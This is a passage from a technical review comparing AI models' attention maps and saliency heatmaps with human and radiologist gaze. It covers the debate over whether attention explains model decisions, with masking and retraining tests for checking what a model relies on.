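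Chen and colleagues also compared people with one another and models with one another. People who answered correctly had slightly more consistent gaze than people who answered incorrectly (AUC 0.895 against 0.864). By contrast, in all six pairs of models, the two attention maps were more alike on questions both models got wrong (correlations of 0.53 to 0.70) than on questions both got right (0.44 to 0.61). The researchers conclude that people converge on the relevant objects, whereas models share a tendency to attend to conspicuous distractors.

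This conclusion is plausible, but the comparison doesn't rule out other explanations. The questions that two models both get wrong may come from photographs with one dominant object, which would draw any model's attention and could also make the question harder. Fewer people answered incorrectly than correctly, so the gaze maps for incorrect answers usually combine fewer recordings, which by itself lowers agreement.

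An intervention on one model supports the broader claim that attention affected the answers. Accuracy fell by 7.4 percentage points when the team replaced the model's attention with random weights, and rose by 8.0 points when they placed it on the relevant objects. But the model could also answer correctly with its attention elsewhere, for instance by using the knowledge that few bowls are made of paper.

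Training the model to avoid distractors as well as attend to the relevant objects raised accuracy only from 53.0% to 53.7% on one test set and from 53.6% to 53.9% on another.

### Predicting where people search

Recent vision-language models can predict human gaze without being trained on gaze data. Besides Qwen, Zhang tested Gemma, another general-purpose model, on photographs from COCO-Search18. When the target object was present, Gemma's search map had an average correlation of 0.70 with the gaze of people searching for it, but only 0.16 with the gaze of people memorising the same photographs.

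The match could mean only that Gemma found the object. People look at a target once they find it, and the model was instructed to point to the target if it was clearly visible. Photographs of suitable settings without the target, such as a kitchen with no sink, are a harder test, because the model has to infer where the object would probably be. On these photographs, Gemma's correlation was 0.40 with searchers and 0.22 with memorisers, and Qwen's was 0.45 and 0.19.

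The table compares predictions with the gaze of people doing the same task. Its last two rows come from earlier work on the same dataset, so small differences between rows may not mean much.

| Model | Search, target present | Search, target absent | Memorising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no gaze training | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Gemma, no gaze training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.42 to 0.43 |
| Model trained on gaze from these tasks | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
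| DeepGaze II, trained on other gaze data | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

Zhang prompted each model 20 times per photograph to list places it would examine, took up to five points from each reply and smoothed them into a map. These maps therefore record the models' replies, not their internal attention. A model can name a sensible place to search even if that place didn't influence its answer about the photograph, just as a person can correctly say that drivers check their mirrors without looking at one.

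Zhang also made maps from the models' attention weights. These maps matched human gaze less well than the written predictions did, but they still matched better when the person and the model had the same task. Zhang chose the layers using human gaze on 54 pilot photographs, which improved the match. Christian and colleagues similarly chose the attention heads that best matched people.

The models differed more clearly from people in the order of their predicted points. On photographs without the target, that order matched human search no better than a random shuffle of the same points. Qwen often wrote that the target was absent before listing places where it might have been, whereas people usually have to look at those places before they can tell. People's gaze was also biased towards the centre in both tasks, while the models' points were biased towards it only in the memory task.

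### Reasoning length as a measure of search effort

Psychologists study visual search by adding distractors and measuring how much longer people take to find a target. A red letter among black ones is obvious however many letters there are, but a red T among red Ls and black Ts takes longer to find with every extra letter. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) gave similar displays to several models. A model has no reaction time comparable to a person's, so Wick counted the tokens (words or parts of words) that each model generated as reasoning before it answered.

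The table shows the average cost of each extra letter for GPT-5.5, the model that gave the clearest results, and for people in an earlier experiment:

| Display | People, T present | People, T absent | GPT-5.5, T present | GPT-5.5, T absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red T among red Ls and black Ts | 9.2 ms | 25.7 ms | 5.0 tokens | 2.9 tokens |
| Black T among black Ls | Not measured | Not measured | 3.8 tokens | 12.5 tokens |

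When the T differed in colour from all the other letters, extra letters added almost no time for people and almost no tokens for models. For harder displays, both measures rose with the number of letters. Wick emphasises that, in the first row, GPT-5.5 generated more tokens per letter when the T was present, whereas people need more time per letter when it is absent because they have to check more of the display. But in the second row, GPT-5.5 showed the order expected of people, so the reversal depends on the display and isn't a general property of how the model searches.

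Reasoning length is a poor measure of difficulty for models that rarely reason at length. Claude Opus 4.8 generated about five tokens on a typical trial of the first kind and still got 98% right with 32 letters. Its difficulties appeared as errors instead, and it was right in 51 of 100 trials when it had to confirm that a display of vertical bars contained no tilted one. GPT-5.5 made no errors on these trials, but it used about three and a half times as many tokens as when it had to rule out a vertical bar among tilted ones. People notice a tilted bar among vertical ones at once. The wording of the question may also have had an effect, because it named a different kind of bar in each case.

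Token counts don't measure where a model looks, and a model may write more just because a picture is busier. Wick therefore shows that search effort can grow in a human-like way, but not that the models examine the same places as people.

*I Spy With My Model's Eye* (Burden, Prunty and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy instead and compared models with 90 people. GPT-4o could locate an odd-coloured digit among any number of others, but when it had to tell a 2 from a 5 by shape, it did worse as the number of digits grew. Like people, it found spheres that seemed lit from below more easily than spheres that seemed lit from above. In Wick's tests, GPT-4o was no better than chance at finding the red T among 32 letters, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both got 98% right, so at least some differences in search accuracy reflect the limits of older models like GPT-4o.

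### Chest X-rays by diagnosis

On chest X-rays, how well models' and radiologists' attention agrees depends on the condition. *CheXthought* (2026) compares two models' Grad-CAM maps with radiologists' visual attention for ten conditions, using 300 X-rays not used in training. Both models were trained on radiologists' written reasoning, and one also on coordinates showing where radiologists directed their attention.

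Learning from the coordinates did not reliably bring the maps closer to the radiologists' attention. The average residual correlation, which is what remains after removing a predictable part of the agreement, fell from 0.083 to −0.004. By condition, the changes were:

- Closer to the radiologists: consolidation and atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung)
- Further from the radiologists: lung opacity, pneumothorax, pneumonia, enlarged heart and oedema (fluid in the lungs)

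Pneumonia often appears on an X-ray as consolidation, yet the results for the two moved in opposite directions. The appearance of the disease doesn't easily explain this pattern, and some of these changes may be noise. A model may also learn to use coordinates in its reasoning without changing which image features drive its answers.

The match also depends on whether the X-ray is abnormal. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues divided their 91 X-rays into 74 abnormal and 17 normal ones. After they corrected for anatomy, a radiologist's gaze had a score of 0.048 with the other radiologists' gaze on abnormal images and −0.056 on normal ones. The corresponding scores for Grad-CAM were 0.045 and −0.047. A normal X-ray has no abnormality to attract the radiologists' gaze or the heatmap, so a poor match there is weak evidence about the model.

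In *Following the Diagnostic Trace* (2026), a chest X-ray model was more accurate with attention maps generated by a network than with maps of radiologists' gaze, by 88.4% to 86.0% on one dataset and 92.4% to 91.3% on another. The paper attributes this to radiologists occasionally looking at places that seem suspicious but contain no lesion. Combining the two kinds of map raised accuracy slightly further, to 88.8% and 92.6%.

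### Four explanations for a mismatch

**The model may be using a shortcut.** The ImageNet classifiers that use background textures and labels probably do this, as does the pneumothorax classifier that relied on chest drains. Fel and colleagues consider shortcuts as likely as superhuman ability to explain the falling agreement between people and models. Researchers can check for a shortcut by replacing the background or erasing the label, and by testing the model on images where the suspected feature no longer accompanies the correct answer. Accuracy will fall if the model relied on a shortcut, but not if it relied on genuine evidence.

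**People can overlook valid evidence.** In Chen and colleagues' experiment, when a step asked for a property, the best object-based model scored 3.24 for attention to relevant objects, while people who answered incorrectly scored 2.03. Those people gave too little attention to evidence that the model's map marked. The comparison slightly favours the model because its score also includes easier questions that nobody got wrong. Clinicians also overlook evidence, for example when they miss a lung nodule that they never fixated.

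Researchers can check this explanation by pointing out the region to people and seeing whether their answers improve. For medical images, they also need a reference that does not depend on the original readers, such as a biopsy or a later scan. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* is about cancers missed even when two people read each mammogram. It compares the models' heatmaps with outlines drawn by two radiologists. Outlines are a better reference than gaze here because the original readers may never have looked at the cancer.

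Qwen's habit of deciding that an object is absent before listing the places it could be is probably a strategy that differs from people's but is adequate, since the model receives the whole photograph at once. The written reasoning may not reflect the actual computation, though, so researchers would have to hide the likely places one at a time and see which affect the answer. They should also check that the model stays accurate on new kinds of scene, because a model that always expects sinks in kitchens could be using a shortcut.

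Zhang found two corner positions that received high attention weights whatever the photograph showed, and set those weights to zero before making the maps. Such positions are called attention sinks. Leaving them in would have lowered agreement with gaze even if the model had used the same evidence as people. Computing maps for many unrelated images exposes this kind of artefact, because the same places stay bright in every map.

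A gaze map and a model's map can also seem mismatched only because one is more spread out than the other. *Comparison of clinical geneticist and computer visual attention in assessing genetic conditions* reduces this problem for photographs of faces by thresholding the gaze map and the classifier's map so that they cover about the same area.

Three experiments together can separate the explanations. Each starts from a feature that the heatmap marks but people did not look at:

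| Explanation | Remove the feature | Test where it no longer accompanies the same answers | Point it out to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Output changes | Accuracy falls | They see no reason to rely on it |
| Overlooked evidence | Output changes | Not possible if the link is genuine | Their answers improve |
| Different strategy | Output changes | Accuracy holds if other evidence remains | They recognise it as evidence but were already right |
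| Measurement artefact | Output hardly changes | Accuracy holds | Their answers don't change |

Researchers should first check whether a mismatch is an artefact of the heatmap, because recomputing a heatmap takes far less work than collecting new images or recruiting more readers. A mismatch can also have several causes at once. A classifier's heatmap might highlight a chest drain, a nodule that the radiologist missed, and an attention sink in the corner, so researchers should test each bright region separately.

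## Whether a heatmap shows what the model relied on

A heatmap can match an expert's gaze without showing what the model relied on. The best-known dispute about whether attention weights show this comes from language models. The experiments used words instead of image patches, but the attention operation is the same.

### Different attention, same answer

If attention weights explain a model's output, they should roughly agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing the weights should change the output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested both expectations on models that classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most were bidirectional LSTMs, which read a text forwards and backwards before an attention layer weights the words.

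For the first test, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when the word was left out, then compared the rankings. Attention correlated only weakly with the gradients, at 0.08 to 0.47 depending on the dataset. The gradient and word-removal rankings generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

For the second test, they changed the weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. Randomly shuffling the weights often hardly affected the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the model had given most weight to "waste". The search found weights that favoured "was" instead, and the model's score stayed at 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

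This can happen because an LSTM mixes information between words before the attention layer weights them. Suppose that after mixing, three words would push the score by 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9. Any weights that add up to one then give a total between 1.9 and 2.1, so the heatmap can change completely while the answer stays the same. Jain and Wallace's results fit this explanation, since attention correlated with gradients at 0.48 to 0.84 in a simpler model that processes each word separately.

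One exception was a model that detected diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. Changing its attention weights often changed a positive answer, probably because the evidence was in a few telltale words. Jain and Wallace also acknowledge that gradients are an imperfect standard and that a text may support several explanations.

### Removing the most attended parts

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) applied a less demanding standard, asking only whether the weights correctly rank the inputs to the attention layer and ignoring any mixing in earlier layers. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to one, and checked whether the model changed its decision about a text's topic or a review's rating.

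In one group of models, the attention layer weighted whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. Removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the decision more often than removing a random one, so the weights contained some information. But in 84 to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the decision. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence was often redundant, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

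They then removed items one after another until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words or sentences, ranking by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention on more than half of the texts. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

This is stronger evidence than the existence of alternative weights, because it tests the weights the model used. It also suggests a problem for images, since a transformer's earlier layers mix information between patches too.

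### A reply and its concessions

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each text and detached them from the part of the model that computes them. Nobody had shown that a trained model would produce such weights. Film reviews in their data average 179 words, and the model reduces each review to one score, so many sets of weights can be expected to give the same result. They also argued that attention can be one valid explanation without being the only one.

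They proposed four tests:

1. Fix all the weights at the same value and retrain. On one news collection the F1 score was 0.960 with equal weights and 0.964 with learned ones, so attention was hardly needed and the dataset could not settle the dispute.
2. Train the same model from eight random starting points. This shows how much attention varies anyway. For texts without diabetes it varied a great deal, which makes the alternative weights look less remarkable.
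3. Give the weights to a small network that processes each word without context, and see whether they help it.
4. Train a complete second model, the adversary, to give the same outputs as the first with different attention.

The fourth test trained an adversary to match the original model's outputs while using different attention weights. The loss was the difference between the two models' outputs minus λ times the KL divergence between their attention weights. Training often succeeded. On film reviews, the adversary had an F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original, although its attention was quite different.

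The third test gave these F1 scores for the small network:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Single sentences from film reviews | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The small network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| The adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

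The original LSTM's weights helped the small network most on three of the four tasks, and the adversary's were usually much worse. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention weights learned in ordinary training contain real information about which words matter. That is convincing, but it is about how useful the words are as evidence. A record of where human readers looked might also help the small network, even though it would contain no information about what the LSTM had used.

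Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the weak correlations in Jain and Wallace's first test, and they confirm that models with different attention can make the same predictions on some tasks. They say this should concern anyone who wants attention to provide the one faithful account of a model's decision. They mainly defend its use as a plausible explanation and maintain that its faithfulness can be tested case by case.

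The effect also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train adversaries for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the method did not produce different attention on either task.

### Transformers

The 2019 experiments mostly tested LSTMs with one attention layer. Transformers have many layers and heads, so the results don't automatically carry over, but later experiments on transformers give little reason to trust their raw attention more.

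Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, included two transformers that answer questions about photographs, VisualBERT and LXMERT. The team took the input with the largest weight in an explanation, removed it, and calculated the change in the model's confidence in its original answer:

ΔC = f(x) − f(x without the input)

If the explanation marks an input as supporting the answer, ΔC should be positive. It was often negative, meaning that the model became more confident when that input was removed. Raw attention was among the worst of the nine methods tested, because attention weights are never negative and so can't distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it. Multiplying the weights by their gradients reduced the problem considerably.

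A comparison with gaze could easily miss this kind of error. A radiologist might study a harmless blood vessel where the model's attention is also high. The gaze and attention maps would then agree on that region, even if the vessel lowered the model's score for its answer, "nodule".

In a more recent example, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compares language models' attention when they follow an instruction not to use a particular word and when they fail to. In the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word received 1.2% of the attention in successes and 1.1% in failures, and "Do not" received 0.6% in both. The paper describes attention as a routing signal that doesn't directly indicate which information the model uses. Since the figures are averages over heads and layers, a few heads could still have behaved differently.

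Researchers find such heads by removing heads one at a time and measuring the effect. According to Kadem and Zheng (2026), Michel and colleagues did this with BERT in 2019 and found that most heads contributed little and that the heads with the highest average attention were not necessarily the most important. Kadem and Zheng themselves consider attention patterns useful for forming hypotheses about a model, which researchers then have to test by intervening. That seems to be the right reading of the evidence so far.

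### Randomisation tests for attribution maps

Attribution maps might be more faithful than attention weights because they start from the model's output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of whether a map depends on what the model has learned, which is a minimum requirement for faithfulness.

The first test replaced the trained weights of an image classifier with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. A map that explains the trained model should change. The second test trained a model on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a model trained on the correct labels.

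Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test, because their maps changed when the network's weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. In the maps from two other methods, a bird was still recognisable after much of the network had been randomised, although the signs of the values had changed.

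Adebayo and colleagues compare the failed maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. Such an outline can coincide with the object a classifier is supposed to recognise. People tend to look at objects, so a map that resembles an outline could also match human gaze moderately well without containing any information about the model.

Whether a saliency method fails the test may depend on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects and trained models to respond to only one of them. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for each trained model and gave a visibly different map for a random model, so it passed the test. A photograph of a single bird may contain little else for any map to highlight. Auditors therefore learn more from images with more than one feature the model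 could rely on, such as an X-ray showing both a collapsed lung and a drain.

A heatmap can pass this test by changing when the weights change, and still mark regions that hardly affect the output. The modest correlation between Grad-CAM and the effects of masking patches suggests that this happens.

### Comparison with radiologists' outlines

Saporta, Gui and colleagues, in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), compared seven kinds of heatmap with expert outlines of ten conditions on chest X-rays. Other radiologists marked the same conditions as a human benchmark. All seven methods did worse than the radiologists, as Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'*. Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM did worst compared with the radiologists on findings that were small or had complex shapes, and that its maps were better placed when the model was more confident.

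*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) compares Grad-CAM maps with expert outlines on 520 findings that radiologists had also marked. The brightest point of the map fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time for a convolutional network and 38.1% for a transformer. The radiologists' marks fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

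As with gaze, a poor match could mean either that the heatmap misrepresents the model or that the model used something other than the lesion. Either way, the low scores show that a doctor can't assume the bright spot on a heatmap marks the disease.

Some developers try to avoid the problem by building the explanation into the model. *MedicalPatchNet*, a patch-based classifier of this kind, performed almost as well as a standard network, with an average AUC of 0.907 on the ten conditions compared with 0.908.

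### Well-placed heatmaps and wrong answers

Heatmaps might still be useful to hospitals if badly placed ones were a sign of wrong answers. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on 25,554 X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data, from Stanford, and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47 and 66% of their models' positive findings were wrong, so there were many errors to detect.

They measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest, by dividing the share of its values inside the chest region by the share of the image that the region covers. Then they calculated how often a correct positive finding scored higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The figures for the convolutional network were:

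| X-rays | Heatmap's concentration on the chest | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

The model's confidence predicted its errors better than the heatmap did everywhere. The heatmap had some value in Hanoi, but a rule that combined it with confidence, fitted at the training hospital, did worse in Hanoi than confidence alone. At the training hospital, more concentrated heatmaps went with slightly more errors after accounting for confidence, while in Hanoi they went with fewer.

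These Grad-CAM maps had passed the randomisation test. After the researchers randomised the last layer, the new maps had almost no correlation with the originals (0.03 for the convolutional network). The maps therefore reflected what the model had learned, but they didn't indicate whether the model was right. Agreement with a radiologist's gaze is a much finer measure than concentration on the chest and might detect more errors, but it would require a gaze recording for every new X-ray, or a program that predicts the gaze.

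Asking radiologists to rate heatmaps wouldn't establish what the model relied on either. In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023), three radiologists rated how useful the maps were and also saw some random ones. Random maps are a good control for politeness or guesswork, but a high rating would still measure how plausible a map looks.

### Human attention as an explanation of a model

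If people and models relied on the same evidence, a human gaze map should work as an explanation of the model. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*.

The study used 144 photographs from 18 categories and two classifiers, ResNet-50 and Xception. The eye-tracking data came from people who either named the object in each picture or explained why it belonged to its category. To measure a map's faithfulness, the researchers covered the photograph with random colours 1% at a time, starting with the map's brightest areas, and recorded how quickly the classifier's score fell. They also ran the test in reverse, revealing the brightest areas first on a black background.

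Liu and colleagues found that human maps were less faithful than both kinds of Grad-CAM map they tested. The classifiers' scores therefore depended more on the regions that Grad-CAM marked than on those where people had looked. Maps from people explaining their answer were more faithful than maps from people only naming the object. Liu and colleagues suggest that people need only enough information to decide when naming an object, while explaining makes them look at more of the relevant features.

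For object detectors, which have to locate every vehicle in a driving scene, maps from people searching for vehicles were instead more faithful than the gradient-based maps in most of the tests. The main exception was the covering test on Faster R-CNN, one of the two detectors, where the team suspects that the fragmented gradient-based maps distorted the scores.

One reason may be that detection allows fewer strategies than classification. A detector has to respond to each car at its location, which is also where people look when searching for cars, whereas a classifier can recognise a scene from many different cues. The existing heatmap methods also explained detectors poorly, so it was easier for the human maps to outperform them.

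Even for detectors, how well a heatmap agreed with human attention was only weakly related to how faithful it was. Across images, the correlation in the revealing test was 0.09 for Faster R-CNN and 0.18 for the other detector, and in the covering test it was not significant for either. At 0.18, gaze agreement accounted for about 3% of the variation in faithfulness. An auditor who accepted the heatmaps that best matched gaze would have ended up with heatmaps only slightly more faithful than the rest.

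### When supervised attention only looks better

Training a model to attend to what people consider important can also separate plausibility from faithfulness. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained LSTMs to judge how one person or thing in a sentence regards or affects another, such as the positive attitude in "I respect my collaborator". Annotators had marked the words that expressed each relation, and the team penalised the KL divergence between these marks and the model's attention. Developers use the same penalty with gaze maps in place of deliberate annotations.

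Accuracy rose on both collections, from 62.4% to 68.7% on MPQA, which covers attitudes in news texts, and from 80.4% to 88.7% on GFBF, which covers good and bad effects. To test faithfulness, the team masked each word in turn to find the one that most affected the model's confidence. They then counted how many words a person would have to check, from most to least attended, to reach that word.

On GFBF, the penalty worked as intended. For correct predictions, the number of words to check fell from 8.5 to 2.0, and attention moved to the words that annotators had marked.

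On MPQA, people preferred the supervised attention in 34.7% of about 700 comparisons and the unsupervised attention in 18.0%, with the rest tied. But the supervised attention was not a good guide to the most influential word. A person using it would have had to check 17 words on average to find that word, and the words ranked above it held 69% of the attention, compared with an expected 50% for a random ranking.

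Zhong and colleagues suspect that annotation length caused the difference. GFBF annotations average fewer than two words, while MPQA annotations average more than four and include words the model may not need. If they are right, gaze maps are more like MPQA annotations, because most of a radiologist's fixations land on places that contribute nothing to the final diagnosis.

More recent work has focused on plausibility. In *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) used human highlights to train the attention of LSTMs on three text collections. After training, the attention resembled the highlights more closely on all three, usually with little or no loss of accuracy. They chose LSTMs partly because preliminary experiments with BERT-like models suggested they were unlikely to find a single layer or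 head with plausible attention. Their method might therefore be hard to apply to current vision-language models, even if the only goal is to make attention look plausible.

### Gaze agreement after training on gaze

Agreement between a model's heatmap and an expert's gaze is useful evidence only if it is more likely when the model relies on the same information as the expert than when it doesn't. Training on gaze removes much of that difference because it rewards agreement in both cases.

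An example with invented numbers shows how gaze training can make a high gaze-agreement score less informative. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model relies on the right region. Among models trained without gaze data, high scores occur in 60% of those that rely on the right region and 20% of those that don't. A high score then raises the auditor's estimate from 50% to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. If the figures are 95% and 90% after gaze training, a high score raises the estimate only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%.

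Testing on new images doesn't solve this problem. High agreement shows that the model can produce human-like maps for images it hasn't seen, but not that it relies on the regions those maps highlight. In the earlier example, the drain's value grew as its attention weight shrank, and the same could happen just as easily on a new X-ray.

In their experiment with human attention, Liu and colleagues also trained the heatmap method, but left the classifiers unchanged. They tuned the method's eight adjustable numbers, which control how it smooths and combines the feature maps and gradients, to match human attention. For the classifiers, the correlation with human maps rose in every case, while faithfulness fell slightly in most. Because the classifiers had not changed, the higher agreement could not mean that they had started to rely more on the evidence humans use. For the detectors, the same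 tuning improved agreement and, in most tests, faithfulness.

### Covering what the expert looked at

An intervention test gives more direct evidence, because it measures the output itself. To check whether a model relies on the region an expert viewed, a researcher can proceed as follows:

1. Choose the region from the gaze map before looking at any results, for example the most viewed 5% of the image.
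2. Record the model's output for the original image.
3. Cover the region and record the output again.
4. Cover an equal area elsewhere, in several places, including any suspected shortcut.
5. Repeat this on many images and compare the average changes.

The fourth step is essential because covering any part of an image may lower the score. Covering the region the expert viewed tests whether the model uses that region. Covering the region the heatmap marks is a separate test of whether the heatmap shows what the model relied on.

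The following example is invented. A model gives an X-ray a probability of 0.92 for a collapsed lung. The radiologist looked mainly at the lung edge, and the model's heatmap overlaps the gaze map well. A chest drain lies next to the edge. The last column gives the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which make changes near 0 or 1 easier to compare:

| Area covered | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 2.44 |
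| Lung edge | 0.89 | 2.09 |
| Equal area over the drain | 0.31 | −0.80 |
| Equal area over the other lung | 0.91 | 2.31 |
| Lung edge and drain | 0.12 | −1.99 |

Covering the drain lowers the log-odds by 3.24, while covering the lung edge lowers them by 0.35, not much more than covering an irrelevant part of the other lung. So on this X-ray the model relies mostly on the drain, despite the high gaze agreement. A Grad-CAM map would probably be too coarse to separate the drain from the lung edge.

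Once the drain is covered, covering the edge as well lowers the log-odds by a further 1.19 (last row), more than three times as much as covering the edge while the drain is visible. The model can use the edge, but it does so mainly when the drain is missing.

### Redundant evidence

If the drain and the lung edge were each enough for a confident answer, covering either one might leave the probability near 0.92. Testing them separately would then make both seem unimportant. Similarly, Serrano and Smith found that deleting the most attended sentence left most decisions unchanged. Kadem and Zheng describe the same problem inside transformers, where removing either of two heads that do the same job has little effect but removing both has a large effect. Other parts of the network can also compensate for a missing head.

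Researchers can reduce the problem by covering several regions at once, as in the last row of the example. The number of combinations grows quickly, though. There are 1,023 ways to cover at least one of ten regions, so in practice researchers have to choose the few that test a particular suspicion.

Researchers can also run the reverse test by showing the model only the viewed region, or by adding a drain to an X-ray of a healthy lung. If adding the drain sharply raises the predicted probability of a collapsed lung, the drain alone can produce the wrong answer, whatever other evidence the model can use.

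### Unnatural images

The model was probably never trained on X-rays with a black rectangle covering part of the lung, so its score may fall because of the rectangle rather than the missing evidence. The shape of the cover can also reveal what it hides, since a narrow black strip over a drain still looks like a tube.

Liu, Li and colleagues cite Hooker and colleagues (2019) on this problem. In their own tests of explanations of question-answering models, they removed each input in three ways and averaged the results. They deleted the input, prevented the model from attending to it, or replaced it with a neutral value. Reporting each result separately would be more informative, because a conclusion that holds for only one removal method may be an effect of that method. In the *ChartGaze* experiment, for instance, masking and blurring the same parts of a chart gave different results.

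Inpainting makes the altered image look more natural by filling the covered area with content that fits its surroundings, such as lung texture in place of a drain. Similarly, according to Kadem and Zheng, some researchers replace an attention head's output with its average instead of zero, so that the network receives more typical values.

But if the inpainting program was trained on X-rays in which drains and collapsed lungs occur together, it may draw part of a new drain, or restore a healthy lung edge that changes the diagnosis. A radiologist should therefore check a sample of the filled images. Inpainting the comparison areas too helps show whether the filling itself affects the score.

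### Retraining

Another way to deal with unnatural images is to train a new model on a training set with the same kind of region covered in every image. Because the new model's training data included covered areas, a drop in accuracy is more likely to come from the lost evidence.

However, retraining a model without drains doesn't show whether the original model relied on them. If the new model does badly, drains contained information that it could not replace, but the original may not have used that information. The original may also have depended heavily on drains even if the new model does well, because the new one can learn to use the lung edge instead.

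Retraining is most useful for checking a suspicion about a whole dataset. *Slicing Through Bias* did this by balancing its X-rays for drains, without covering anything. To find out what a trained model used on one patient's X-ray, researchers still have to change that X-ray and run the same model again.
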